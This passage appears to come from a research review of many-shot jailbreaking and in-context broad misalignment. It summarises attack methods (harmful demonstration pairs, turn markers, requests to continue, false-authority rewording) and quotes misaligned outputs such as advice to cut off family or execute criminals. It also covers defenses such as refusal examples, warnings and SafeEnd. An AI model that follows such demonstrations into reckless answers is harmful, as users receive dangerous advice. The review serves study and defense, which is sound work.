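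Kim and colleagues' results for Gemini 1.5 Pro are a useful comparison because its context window holds more than a million tokens. Harmful pairs succeeded 21% of the time with 256 pairs and 31% with 512, with no jump like the one on Llama-3.1-70B. At 512, repeating a single harmless pair succeeded only 3% of the time and repeating a single harmful pair only 1%, so length alone wasn't enough. The variety of the demonstrations seems to have mattered more than whether they were harmful, since repeating a harmful pair did no better than repeating a harmless one.

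### Answers and likelihoods

Kim and colleagues measured whether models actually gave harmful answers. They used greedy decoding, which can miss large changes in probability.

On Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers fell steadily as they added demonstrations, while the attack success rate stayed close to zero. They treat this as a reason to distrust likelihoods. But in the mixture theory, a model can learn from the demonstrations even when the attack fails.

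Their other, more serious objection is that negative log-likelihood tends to fall as the context gets longer, whether or not the text is harmful. Researchers would have to score the same harmful answers after harmless text of the same length to find out how much of an attack curve this effect explains.

The judge may also have overcounted successes. GPT-4o was about 96% accurate on 500 samples from existing datasets, but its instructions focused on whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so a confused answer from a model near its limit could count as a success. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals and harmful answers separately. Mistral-7B refused less often with longer contexts, but its share of harmful answers fell slightly, from 58% to 54.5%.

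The small spread between repeated runs is also misleading. With one harmful pair on Llama-3.1-70B, the standard deviation over five runs was about 3 percentage points. In a separate experiment, where the pair apparently changed from run to run, the average was 32% and the standard deviation was 31 points. Single harmless pairs averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. The advantage of harmless pairs in short prompts may well be real, but the exact rates depend heavily on which examples the researchers used.

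### When harmful examples cause refusals

Newer models may respond more cautiously when the prompt contains a list of harmful answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta fine-tuned its models to behave safely after unsafe demonstrations in the prompt. Harmless text would not trigger this defense, so it could work better as an attack even if the model was able to learn from harmful examples.

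Kim and colleagues' results on Llama-3.1-8B fit this explanation. With eight pairs after the hostile instruction, the success rate was 0% for harmful pairs, 22% for harmless ones and 40% for meaningless ones. Instruction tuning had reversed the order found in the base version of the same model, where harmful pairs worked better than harmless ones, as one would expect from in-context learning.

The result was even clearer with a stronger hostile instruction. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 93% of the time with two harmful pairs, 44% with eight and never with 16 or more. Some of this decline may have happened because the instruction lost influence as the text after it grew, since success with harmless pairs also fell eventually. But under the milder instruction, success fell much sooner with harmful pairs than with harmless ones.

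This suggests that training can change both a model's starting point and how it responds to harmful demonstrations. In Bayesian terms, a harmful pair may have become evidence for refusing.

The evidence for this is limited because the harmful requests in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* often worked when the prompt used the real markers between speakers, but almost never worked on the same model with imitated ones. Kim and colleagues used the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:", which may explain why their harmful pairs had so little effect. They also took their pairs from public datasets and suggest that attacks might depend on harmful examples the model hasn't seen before. The model may still learn from harmful examples that are new to it or look like its own earlier answers.

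### Evidence that content matters

The result with imitated markers is also good evidence that length alone doesn't explain the success rate in short prompts. The harmful content stayed the same and the length changed little, yet the success rate on one dataset fell from 45% to 1%. Those prompts took up less than 5% of Llama 3.1's context window.

Zhang and colleagues held the number of demonstrations at eight and varied how many were harmful. In their text attack on GPT-5.4, the success rate was 12% when a quarter were harmful, 29% at half, 35% at three quarters and 36% when all were. With no demonstrations it was 11%, so eight mostly harmless examples had almost no effect. On Gemini-3.5, the rate rose from 17% to 40% over the same range. But the harmless examples may have actively encouraged safe answers. Results from eight demonstrations are also weak evidence about prompts with hundreds.

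Anil and colleagues' finding that demonstrations on one topic can fail where a mixture of other topics works also points to content.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tracked the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on a fixed harmful request. As the number of harmful demonstrations before the request rose from 1 to 16, the activity moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests toward the region typical of harmless ones. This is consistent with the models learning from the demonstrations, but without a comparison using harmless text of equal length, it isn't clear how much of the movement came from the harmful content and how much from the longer context.

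Longer contexts seem to weaken safety in some models. *LongSafety* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the context grew, while the relevance of the text seemed to matter more for other models. Shah and colleagues also found that relevant harmless text weakened refusals much more than irrelevant text, and that the position of the request mattered. However, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that 15 newer frontier models generally still refused explicitly stated harmful requests in long contexts.

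### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

It is hard to change only the length of a prompt. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tried to do so by masking the extra text so that the model couldn't attend to it. Performance on ordinary tasks still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 masked tokens. But masking also separates the visible tokens by large gaps in position, which models never encounter in training. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a model retrieved information from 32,000-token prompts with 96% to 99% accuracy when neutral filler was visible, and 48% to 54% when it was masked.

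*LongGuard* (2026) used a better design to study safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe. One set of prompts surrounded an unsafe passage with harmless text, while the other repeated the passage to reach the same length. As prompts grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, detection fell by about 51 percentage points with harmless filler but only about 18 with repetition. Most of the loss therefore came from the unsafe passage making up a smaller share of the text, and less of it from length.

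For many-shot attacks, a proper control would keep these things the same:

- the number of pairs and the length of each question and answer
- the markers between speakers and the opening instruction
- the final request and its position
- the distance from the end of the model's usable window
- the harmful answers that the researchers score

Even then, no single replacement for the harmful question-answer pairs is neutral. If the questions stay harmful but the answers become refusals, the examples teach the model to refuse. If the questions and answers both become harmless, the topic changes, and the examples may teach the model to answer everything. Researchers would need to test both versions, plus ordinary prose, each at several lengths well below the context limit.

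### What happens to the slope

Suppose that 32 harmful demonstrations lower the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer by 16 points, and that a neutral context of the same length lowers it by 4. The harmful content then accounts for the other 12. If, after safety training, the demonstrations still lowered it by 16 but the neutral context lowered it by 10, the harmful content would account for only 6. The attack curve would fall just as far as before, even though the effect of the harmful content had halved. An unchanged slope therefore does not prove that in-context learning is unchanged.

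This affects how to read the experiments on Claude models. Anil and colleagues compared the same kinds of prompts before and after training, so their finding that harmful answers kept becoming more likely at about the same rate still stands. But their interpretation, that the model was still learning from the examples as fast as before, holds only if training didn't change the effect of length. Their harmless control doesn't test this, because it measured the probability of harmless answers after harmless examples. A test would need to measure the probability of harmful answers after harmless examples.

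A flat curve is easier to interpret. If harmful answers become no more likely over 48 demonstrations, then neither in-context learning nor context length is making them more likely, unless the two effects cancel out. This objection is therefore weaker against the flattening that Ackerman and Panickssery achieved.

If context length contributes to the effect, estimates of how many demonstrations an attacker needs can also still hold, as long as the demonstrations stay the same length. But an attacker who shortened them to fit more into the window would gain less. Extrapolations are the least reliable, because a curve measured over a few thousand tokens may mostly reflect content, while one extended to the end of the window could include a failure that has little to do with the examples.

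## Broad misalignment from narrow examples in the prompt

Harmful demonstrations can also change how a model answers harmless questions. In one experiment, the prompt gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro several examples of reckless advice, followed by a question from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. The model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. When the prompt presented the same examples as excerpts from documents, the model suggested learning a few phrases of the local language and gradually getting to know people.

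In broad misalignment, narrow examples lead a model to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect from fine-tuning in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, and call it emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% before.

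In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied broad misalignment caused by a prompt alone. According to them, Afonin and colleagues first reported this effect and explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context. Liu and colleagues asked what kind of context a model follows. The earlier prompts both showed the model harmful text and invited it to continue that text, so the two possible causes couldn't be separated.

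### The same answers as demonstrations or documents

The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Pro and two kinds of bad advice, about risky investments and about extreme sports. For each subject, the researchers drew ten separate sets of eight harmful answers and presented every set in two ways:

- As demonstrations, each answer followed the question that had prompted it, and the prompt ended with a new question for the assistant to answer.
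- As documents, the same answers appeared word for word and in the same order, but as excerpts to consult, without the original questions.

The model then answered 64 questions under each presentation. Some were about its values or wishes, and others were requests for advice on making money quickly, physical risks or medical safety. Because reckless financial advice might carry over to a question about quick money, the researchers also analyzed a strict subset of 35 questions. Without looking at the model's answers, they removed every question related to finance, physical or operational risk, medicine, illegality or people in acute difficulty.

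Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Incoherent answers stayed in the total and counted as not misaligned. Dropping them could have inflated the misalignment rate for formats that produced many incoherent answers.

These thresholds need checking because small changes in scoring can greatly change the measured rate of misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers from fine-tuned models and got misalignment rates between 3.7% and 12.9%, depending on the judge and on how they treated scores exactly at the threshold. To check the thresholds, Liu and colleagues had two people label 320 answers without knowing which prompt had produced them. The two agreed on 98% of the answers, and a third person settled the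 other six.

| Share of misaligned answers | Finance, demonstrations | Finance, documents | Sports, demonstrations | Sports, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 questions | 30.6% | 0.6% | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| 35 unrelated questions | 28.6% | 1.1% | 31.4% | 1.4% |
| Human labels, 80 answers each | 31.3% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 1.3% |

The gap on all 64 questions was 30.0 percentage points for finance (95% confidence interval roughly 20 to 41) and 31.6 for sports (roughly 22 to 42). In both subjects, demonstrations produced more misaligned answers than documents for each of the ten sets of advice. If the presentation made no difference, the chance of all ten differences being in the same direction would be 2 in 1,024 for each subject.

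The effect extended to questions that didn't resemble the examples, since the gap hardly shrank on the 35 unrelated ones. Finance demonstrations raised the rate on 21 of those 35 questions and sports demonstrations on 22, so the average combines questions with a large effect and questions with none.

The researchers repeated the test with 35 new questions and four prompt formats. The gaps were larger, between 51 and 68 points, but the new questions came from a collection designed to bring out particular character traits, so the higher rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The repeated tests do show that the result doesn't depend on one set of questions or one prompt format.

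The subject of the advice also mattered. In smaller tests with a single set of examples, examples of false beliefs led to misaligned answers about 16% of the time, compared with less than 5% for examples of bad medical advice. Betley and colleagues list bad medical advice among the datasets that cause broad misalignment through fine-tuning. The in-context effect is therefore not just a weaker version of the fine-tuning effect, at least on Gemini.

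### An invitation to continue

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways at once. Demonstrations include the original questions, have a question-and-answer layout and end with an open place for the next answer. To find out which of these matters, Liu and colleagues presented one set of eight financial answers in eight formats and collected 128 answers for each:

| Presentation of the same harmful answers | Misaligned answers |
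|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Documents without a heading | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as case reports about others | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same way | 68.0% |

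Examples laid out as questions and answers had almost no effect when a label said the answers were someone else's or were mistakes. When the prompt explicitly asked the model to continue, even documents led to misaligned answers, and to more of them than the plain demonstrations did. Liu and colleagues use the term "continuation framing" for prompts that present text as behavior to continue rather than as information to use.

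The request might have done the damage by itself, or the length of the text might have played a part. In the next experiment the researchers therefore wrote safe answers on the same subjects, each within two words of the length of its harmful counterpart. They tested both kinds of text with and without the request, using the 35 unrelated questions:

| Text in the prompt | Request to continue | Finance | Sports |
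|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | Yes | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Broad misalignment was common only when the text was harmful and the prompt asked the model to continue it. The researchers measured this interaction by taking the effect of the request with harmful text and subtracting its effect with safe text. For sports, this is (54.3 − 1.4) − (0.0 − 0.0), or 52.9 points. The result would have been close to zero if the effects of the two factors had been additive.

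Matching the lengths was worthwhile because differences in length have misled researchers in this field before. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that when models misaligned by fine-tuning seemed to recover after very few good examples, a difference in response length explained most of the recovery. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, safe text of the same length had no effect, which rules out the possibility that harmless filler text weakened the model's safeguards.

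The results add a condition to the mixture theory, in which each harmful demonstration is evidence that the text comes from a harmful writer. Harmful text is strong evidence about the next answer only if the prompt implies that the next answer should resemble it. A safe writer is as unlikely to write a harmful answer in a document as in a demonstration, but a safe assistant may well be given such a document to read.

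Presentation also matters in fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues found that the same insecure code didn't cause similar misalignment when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) turned advice into code and code into advice in three training datasets, without changing their content. This cut the rate of broad misalignment by 52.5% on average.

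### Who seems to be speaking

Chat models receive text in messages with different roles, which developers train them to treat differently. A system message usually contains the developer's instructions, a user message contains the user's request, an assistant message contains the model's earlier reply, and a tool message contains the output of a program such as a search engine. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that gives each instruction a level of authority. Under an early version of the rules, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models were to treat instructions inside quoted text and tool outputs as information by default, rather than as commands.

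Liu and colleagues tested whether a message's role affects broad misalignment by placing the same harmful answers either in earlier assistant messages or in tool outputs. They asked the 35 trait questions with each of three sets of examples, which gave 105 answers per condition. This time they also tested xAI's Grok 4.1.

| Model and subject | Assistant history | Assistant history, with request | Tool outputs | Tool outputs, with request |
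|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

When asked to continue, Gemini followed the harmful pattern about equally often whether it came from the assistant or from a tool. Grok followed it when it came from the assistant but almost never when it came from a tool. In one pair of answers about how society should treat criminals, Grok recommended executing all of them when the pattern came from the assistant, but declined to continue the pattern and recommended rehabilitation when it came from a tool.

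The difference on Grok is large, at 34.3 points for finance and 17.1 for sports, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. However, the questions came from only seven groups, and a stricter test that treated each group as one unit wasn't significant at the usual level after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

The result is consistent with xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which reports results on AgentDojo, a test in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an AI agent's tools return. These attacks succeeded 5% of the time when Grok 4.1 reasoned before answering and 1% when it didn't. But xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives a rate of 33% on the same benchmark, so the resistance may not carry over from one version to the next. SpaceXAI has since released Grok 4.6, which would need to be tested separately.

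The table also shows that, without the request, a real history of harmful assistant messages led Gemini to misaligned answers in less than 5% of cases. Written-out demonstrations, also without the request, had produced them in 53% to 68% of cases on the same 35 questions. If the model were inferring what kind of assistant it is from its own past behavior, the real history should have produced misaligned answers at least as often.

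Perhaps Gemini treats examples written in a single block as a description of the task, and an earlier conversation as a record that its next answer needn't match. Ackerman and Panickssery found the opposite pattern in a Llama model, where many-shot attacks worked better with real turn markers. The two experiments used different models and counted different things as harm, so we can't tell which difference explains the contrast.

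The judge probably underestimated some of these rates. One person checked 80 answers from the later experiments and confirmed all 14 that the judge had labeled misaligned, but found 20 that it had missed. Of the 11 answers in the sample that Gemini gave after a request to continue, the reviewer labeled all 11 misaligned and the judge labeled only two. The sample was chosen to include difficult cases, so it can't be used to calculate a corrected rate. All the missed answers came from conditions that encouraged misalignment, so correcting the errors would widen the reported gaps.

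Many AI products search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this with Gemini, using a collection in which half the documents were harmful and half were safe. When the prompt presented the retrieved documents as evidence, the model gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of questions on the same subject as the documents for finance and 2.6% for sports. The rates were 18.8% and 54.5% with an instruction to follow the behavior in the documents.

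Harmful answers to unrelated questions were harder to produce this way. For finance, the request led to only seven coherent misaligned answers out of 256, too few to distinguish clearly from chance. A few bad documents in a search index therefore seem unlikely to make Gemini broadly misaligned by accident, but they can make it give bad advice on their own subject if something else in the prompt encourages imitation.

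### Models without the effect

Most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested showed little or no broad misalignment after demonstrations. Demonstrations of financial advice raised Grok 4.1's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 10.9%, and demonstrations of false beliefs raised it to 12.5%. Kimi K2.5 reached 6.2% with false beliefs and 1.6% with financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers.

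The zeros come from a short screening test with 16 questions and 32 answers per condition. A model that gave no misaligned answers out of 32 could still have a true misalignment rate of up to about 10%. The test would have detected an effect as large as Gemini's, but it could have missed one the size of Grok's.

The screening also compared only demonstrations with documents and didn't include an explicit request to continue. A model might not follow a set of examples on its own but still follow a direct request. The open model gpt-oss-20B, which Liu and colleagues used to study internal activity, gave misaligned answers in 20.3% of cases after harmful financial text with a request to continue, and in none without the request.

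The researchers also tested open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters and up to 128 demonstrations. In nearly every test, the rate was below 3% for both demonstrations and documents. The exception was Qwen3-32B without reasoning, whose rate with 128 examples of sports advice was 9.6% after demonstrations and 7.7% after documents. Even there, the demonstrations had little more effect than the documents. When given many examples of reckless advice, most of these models refused or became incoherent.

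Safety training may explain why some models resist, but the experiments can't establish this because they don't compare any model before and after such training. Incoherent answers after 128 examples aren't a sign of safety, because the model may be too weak to follow the pattern, and a stronger model with the same training might follow it.

### More examples, fewer misaligned answers

In most many-shot experiments, harmful answers became more likely as the researchers added demonstrations. Broad misalignment on Gemini followed a different course:

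| Demonstrations | Financial advice | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| 48 | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% |

(These are shares of the coherent answers.)

With financial advice, two examples were enough for the full effect, which weakened beyond eight examples as the model refused more often. With false beliefs, the misalignment rate rose at first and then stayed roughly level up to 32 examples. With documents, the rate was at most 1.6% at every length.

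The financial results don't fit a steadily falling attack curve. Neither the power law nor a mixture of one harmful and one safe writer allows a harmful answer to become less likely again as the number of demonstrations grows. A mixture with a third behavior can make harmful answers more likely at first and then less likely.

Suppose that a model can answer normally, answer recklessly or refuse because the prompt looks suspicious. Before any demonstrations, reckless answers are a hundredth as likely as normal ones, and refusals a thousandth. Each demonstration of reckless advice then triples the odds of a reckless answer over a normal one and quadruples the odds of a refusal over a normal one. In this invented example, the probabilities are:

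| Demonstrations | Normal | Reckless | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 48.4% | 39.2% | 12.4% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 32 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The odds of a reckless answer over a normal one keep tripling to the end of the range, so the model never stops learning the harmful behavior, but refusals grow faster. The negative log-likelihood of a reckless answer would fall from 4.6 with no demonstrations to 0.7 with eight, then climb to 6.9 with 32. A researcher would see an ordinary attack curve if they tested only up to eight demonstrations, and would conclude that the model was safe if they tested only 32.

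Kim and colleagues' results on Llama-3.1-8B may have a similar explanation, since a few harmful pairs after a hostile instruction worked and a longer list didn't. But in Anil and colleagues' experiment, which also used harmless questions, Claude 2.0 produced insults more and more often as the number of demonstrations rose to 256. That model may not have learned to treat a long list of bad answers as suspicious. The tasks also differ, because an insult test requires the model to repeat exactly the behavior in the examples, while broad misalignment requires it to extend the behavior to new subjects.

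Liu and colleagues don't claim that the number of demonstrations caused the decline. They used only one set of examples for these tests, so the later examples may have been less effective, or the longer prompt itself may have mattered. Repeating the test with several sets, and counting refusals separately at each length, would make the result clearer. If the decline is real, a developer can't rely on a short context window to prevent broad misalignment. The protection would also make the model less useful, because the model avoids harmful answers to harmless questions partly by refusing to answer them.

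### Marking the text as evidence

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a developer can prevent the effect with a system message telling the model to treat the supplied text as untrusted evidence. They used two attacks on Gemini. In the first, they directly asked the model to continue the harmful pattern. In the second, they reworded the request and falsely claimed higher authority. They ran each attack with and without the system message, keeping the user's message identical.

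| Attack | Finance, no system message | Finance, with it | Sports, no system message | Sports, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 53.3% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| False authority | 40.0% | 0.0% | 56.2% | 0.0% |

Each of the four protected conditions produced 105 answers, none of them misaligned, so the true rate in each is below about 3.5% with 95% confidence. Every observed rate was again zero in a second version, in which the user's message also marked the untrusted text with tags. The human reviewer found that none of 12 answers from protected prompts were misaligned, compared with 14 of 16 from unprotected ones.

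The protection didn't stop the model from using information in the text. In a separate test, Gemini had to find a verification code that appeared only in the untrusted part of the prompt while an attacker tried to make it report the code as invalid. It found the code in all 64 cases with the system message, but in only 15 under one attack without it.

This is strong evidence for a narrow claim. The researchers tested attacks on one model, and the attacker didn't adjust them after seeing the defense. They call the second attack adaptive because it rewords the first, but a determined attacker would try many wordings and keep the ones that worked. The message also described the text as untrusted from a position of authority, and the same words in a user message might not have worked.

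Both attacks contained an explicit request, so the experiment doesn't show how the message would affect attacks that use demonstrations alone. The researchers also didn't check whether a model can still learn from useful examples in the marked text. A model that treats all examples as evidence might extract a code correctly but miss a format or style that the user wanted it to copy. The developer therefore has to know in advance which parts of the prompt are data and which are legitimate examples. Some other protections applied when the model is run don't require this.

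### Is this ordinary instruction following?

A skeptic could say that Gemini was following the prompt, which asked it to continue a pattern, whether reckless or sensible. Gupta and colleagues warn that apparent misalignment can come from following ambiguous instructions or playing a role, and that experiments need to test these simpler explanations. Liu and colleagues accept that instruction following predicts the interaction they found.

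Several of the results support the skeptic. When a short description of a misaligned persona replaced the examples, Gemini gave misaligned answers 68.8% of the time in the finance version and 42.2% in the sports version, compared with 41.4% and 23.4% for plain demonstrations. That the description produced more misaligned answers than the examples is easy to explain if the model mainly uses the examples to infer what role to play. The weak effect of a real assistant history and the ease with which a higher-ranking instruction stopped the attacks also support this explanation.

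The request to continue also covered the attitude and decision rule behind the examples, which can apply to any subject. A model that then gives reckless advice about loneliness has arguably understood the request correctly. The 54.3% result in the content experiment is therefore weak evidence that a narrow habit spreads unexpectedly, though it is good evidence that harmful text and continuation framing work together.

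Plain demonstrations are harder to dismiss as instruction following. They contain no request to be reckless in general, and all eight examples concern a single subject. A model could follow them fully by giving bad financial advice and answering everything else normally. Gemini instead gave misaligned answers to 28.6% of the unrelated questions. Instruction following doesn't explain why the model inferred such a broad instruction from such narrow examples. The documents show that it could recognize when the same text called for no change in behavior.

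The skeptic's explanation also doesn't make the behavior harmless. Safety training is supposed to stop a model from following some instructions, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave no misaligned answers when shown the same kind of demonstrations. The practical risk depends on who wrote the prompt. Users who ask for a reckless persona are unlikely to be misled by it, but a user could be harmed if an attacker or a careless developer put the examples in the prompt without the user's knowledge.

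It is less clear whether the in-context effect and the fine-tuning effect are the same phenomenon. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define emergent misalignment as a change caused by fine-tuning, which excludes the in-context version. They also describe the cause of the fine-tuning effect as unresolved, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. Similar rates from prompting and fine-tuning would therefore not be enough to show that the two effects have the same cause.

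Liu and colleagues found a direction of internal activity in gpt-oss-20B that was associated with the combination of harmful text and a request to continue. Pushing the activity along this direction didn't produce misaligned answers, and pushing against it didn't reduce them any more clearly than the control directions did. They conclude that the direction accompanies the behavior, but that there is no evidence it causes the behavior.

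A measurement by Li and colleagues offers a more promising test. Using a model's internal activity before fine-tuning, they measured how far each question was from the average of the training examples. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training examples tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The trend did not appear when they gave a model a harmful persona through its prompt. Researchers could make the same comparison using demonstrations in the prompt of an open model that shows the effect. If harm decreased with distance from the examples, the demonstrations would resemble fine-tuning. If it didn't, that would support the view that they work like an instruction to play a role.

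## Defenses applied when the model is run

A company that runs a model can also defend it without retraining by adding text to the prompt. Since harmful demonstrations can teach a model to comply with harmful requests, demonstrations of refusal might teach it to refuse again. Early versions of this defense helped against short attacks but did little against long ones. A 2026 version that adds a single refusal at the end of the prompt nearly stopped long attacks too, but the proposed explanation of why it works is doubtful.

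### Refusals before the user's text

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* introduced In-Context Defense alongside the In-Context Attack. For the defense, the developer puts one or two harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, before the user's prompt.

The paper's mixture theorem has a second half that covers this defense. Here λ is again the initial weight on the model's harmful part, Δ the evidence per demonstration and ε the acceptable error. The number of refusals that brings the model within ε of its safe part is

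k ≥ (1/Δ)·(ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

The middle term is ln(1/λ) in the attacker's version of the formula and ln(1/(1 − λ)) in the defender's. With λ = 0.001, these are 6.9 and 0.001. If Δ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the attacker needs five demonstrations and the defender needs two. Wei and colleagues say this fits their experiments, in which one or two refusals made a clear difference.

However, the formula describes a model that nobody is attacking. With λ = 0.001, such a model is within 0.1 of its safe part without any added examples. During an attack, the harmful demonstrations have already shifted the odds toward harmful behavior. If both kinds of example are equally strong evidence, each refusal cancels only one harmful demonstration, so adding two refusals to 200 harmful demonstrations still leaves the equivalent of 198.

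Wei and colleagues mostly tested the defense against attacks that don't use demonstrations. These are the success rates without the defense and with two refusals:

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix found on other models | 60% → 4% | 21% → 0% | 35% → 21% | 1% → 0% |
| Prompts written by a second language model | 59% → 48% | 26% → 2% | 43% → 12% | 20% → 2% |
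| Adversarial suffix found with the defense in place | 95% → 75% | 38% → 20% | 63% → 24% | Not tested |

The defense did little harm to answer quality or speed. On MT-Bench, Vicuna's score fell from 6.68 to 6.59 and GPT-4's rose from 8.89 to 9.24, and answers took at most 2% longer. But the defense was much weaker when the attacker could search for a suffix while the refusals were already in the prompt, as in the last row.

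The researchers also tested it on Vicuna against their own attack by demonstration:

| Refusals at the start | 1 harmful demonstration | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| Two | 1% | 36% | 56% |

With ten harmful demonstrations, adding one refusal cut the odds that the attack succeeded by a factor of 4.7. A second refusal cut them by only a further factor of 1.1, and the attack still worked more than half the time. This contradicts the simple theory's assumption that each refusal provides a fixed amount of evidence.

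### Warning texts and a longer attack

Anil and colleagues tested In-Context Defense on Claude 2.0 against attacks with 205 demonstrations and final requests about deception. It lowered the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%. Adding text before and after the prompt that warned the assistant about being jailbroken lowered the rate to 2%. Shorter attacks showed a similar pattern.

The refusals reduced the odds of the attack succeeding by a factor of 1.3, and the warnings reduced them by a factor of about 77. The warnings may have worked better because they describe the danger, while a refusal only shows how an assistant answered some other request. Position could also matter, since the refusals came before all 205 harmful demonstrations and part of the warning text came after them. The researchers used both warnings together, so their result doesn't show which one caused the reduction.

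They didn't measure how much the warnings degrade performance in ordinary use, and left that to future research. A warning that makes a model treat every long prompt as a possible attack could stop attacks but also make the model refuse harmless requests.

### One refusal after the request

Wei and colleagues suggested that a developer could put the safe examples after the conversation instead of before it. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, published in May 2026, proposes a defense of this kind called SafeEnd. It uses the same example for every model and prompt, a request about bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal.

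The model reads the attacker's demonstrations, then the user's request, then the added example. This order is unusual because the prompt ends with a finished refusal of a different request. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed, so the models evidently still answered the user's request. But the researchers warn that the example may interact with an application's own formatting or system message.

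On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared SafeEnd with three other defenses that need no training:

| Defense | Many-shot success, HarmBench | Many-shot success, AdvBench | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 74.8% | None |
| In-Context Defense with ten refusals | 55.0% | 65.0% | 0.3 seconds |
| Filter for improbable text | 56.5% | 67.0% | 0.9 seconds |
| Generating and ranking five answers | 52.0% | 61.0% | 7.5 seconds |
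| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.05 seconds |

The full comparison also covered a stronger many-shot attack and two multi-turn attacks. SafeEnd cut the average success rate across the four attacks and two benchmarks from 76.7% to 2.8% on Llama and from 45.2% to 1.9% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On Llama, the rate was about 33% after training with MTSA and 30% after training with MUSE. The plain many-shot attack already failed about 90% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and SafeEnd roughly halved its success rate.

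The side effects were small, and the low attack success rate doesn't come from refusing everything. Llama's score on school math fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and its score on long documents fell from 27.0 to 26.8. Its refusal rate on the harmless requests in XSTest rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. The largest relative change was in Qwen's refusal rate on the harmless requests in OKTest, which rose from 1.6% to 3.2%.

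Longer attacks didn't overcome the defense either. As the number of demonstrations rose from 32 to 256, the success rate with SafeEnd stayed at or below 4.2% on Llama, 3.5% on Qwen, 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3. The size of the improvement on Qwen at 32 demonstrations is uncertain because the paper reports two different success rates without the defense, 39.5% and 22.0%.

### The implicit fine-tuning account

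SafeEnd is based on a measured shift in the model's internal activity at the last token of a fixed harmful request. As the number of demonstrations grew to 16, this activity came to resemble the activity for a harmless request. The paper calls this shift activation drift.

They interpret the drift as implicit fine-tuning, meaning that reading harmful demonstrations changes the model's activity as if someone had briefly trained it on them. Their argument has three steps:

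1. Fine-tuning on a harmful answer would move the model's weights, θ, a small distance in the direction that makes the answer more likely. This is the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss L, the error that training reduces.
2. The researchers treat the activity Z(x) at the request x, after the model has read N demonstrations, as the activity that the model would have after one such training step, using the average gradient over the N demonstrations.
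3. If the step is small, calculus gives a simple approximation to the resulting change in activity.

change in Z(x) ≈ −(η/N)·Σ ∇Z(x)·∇Lᵢ

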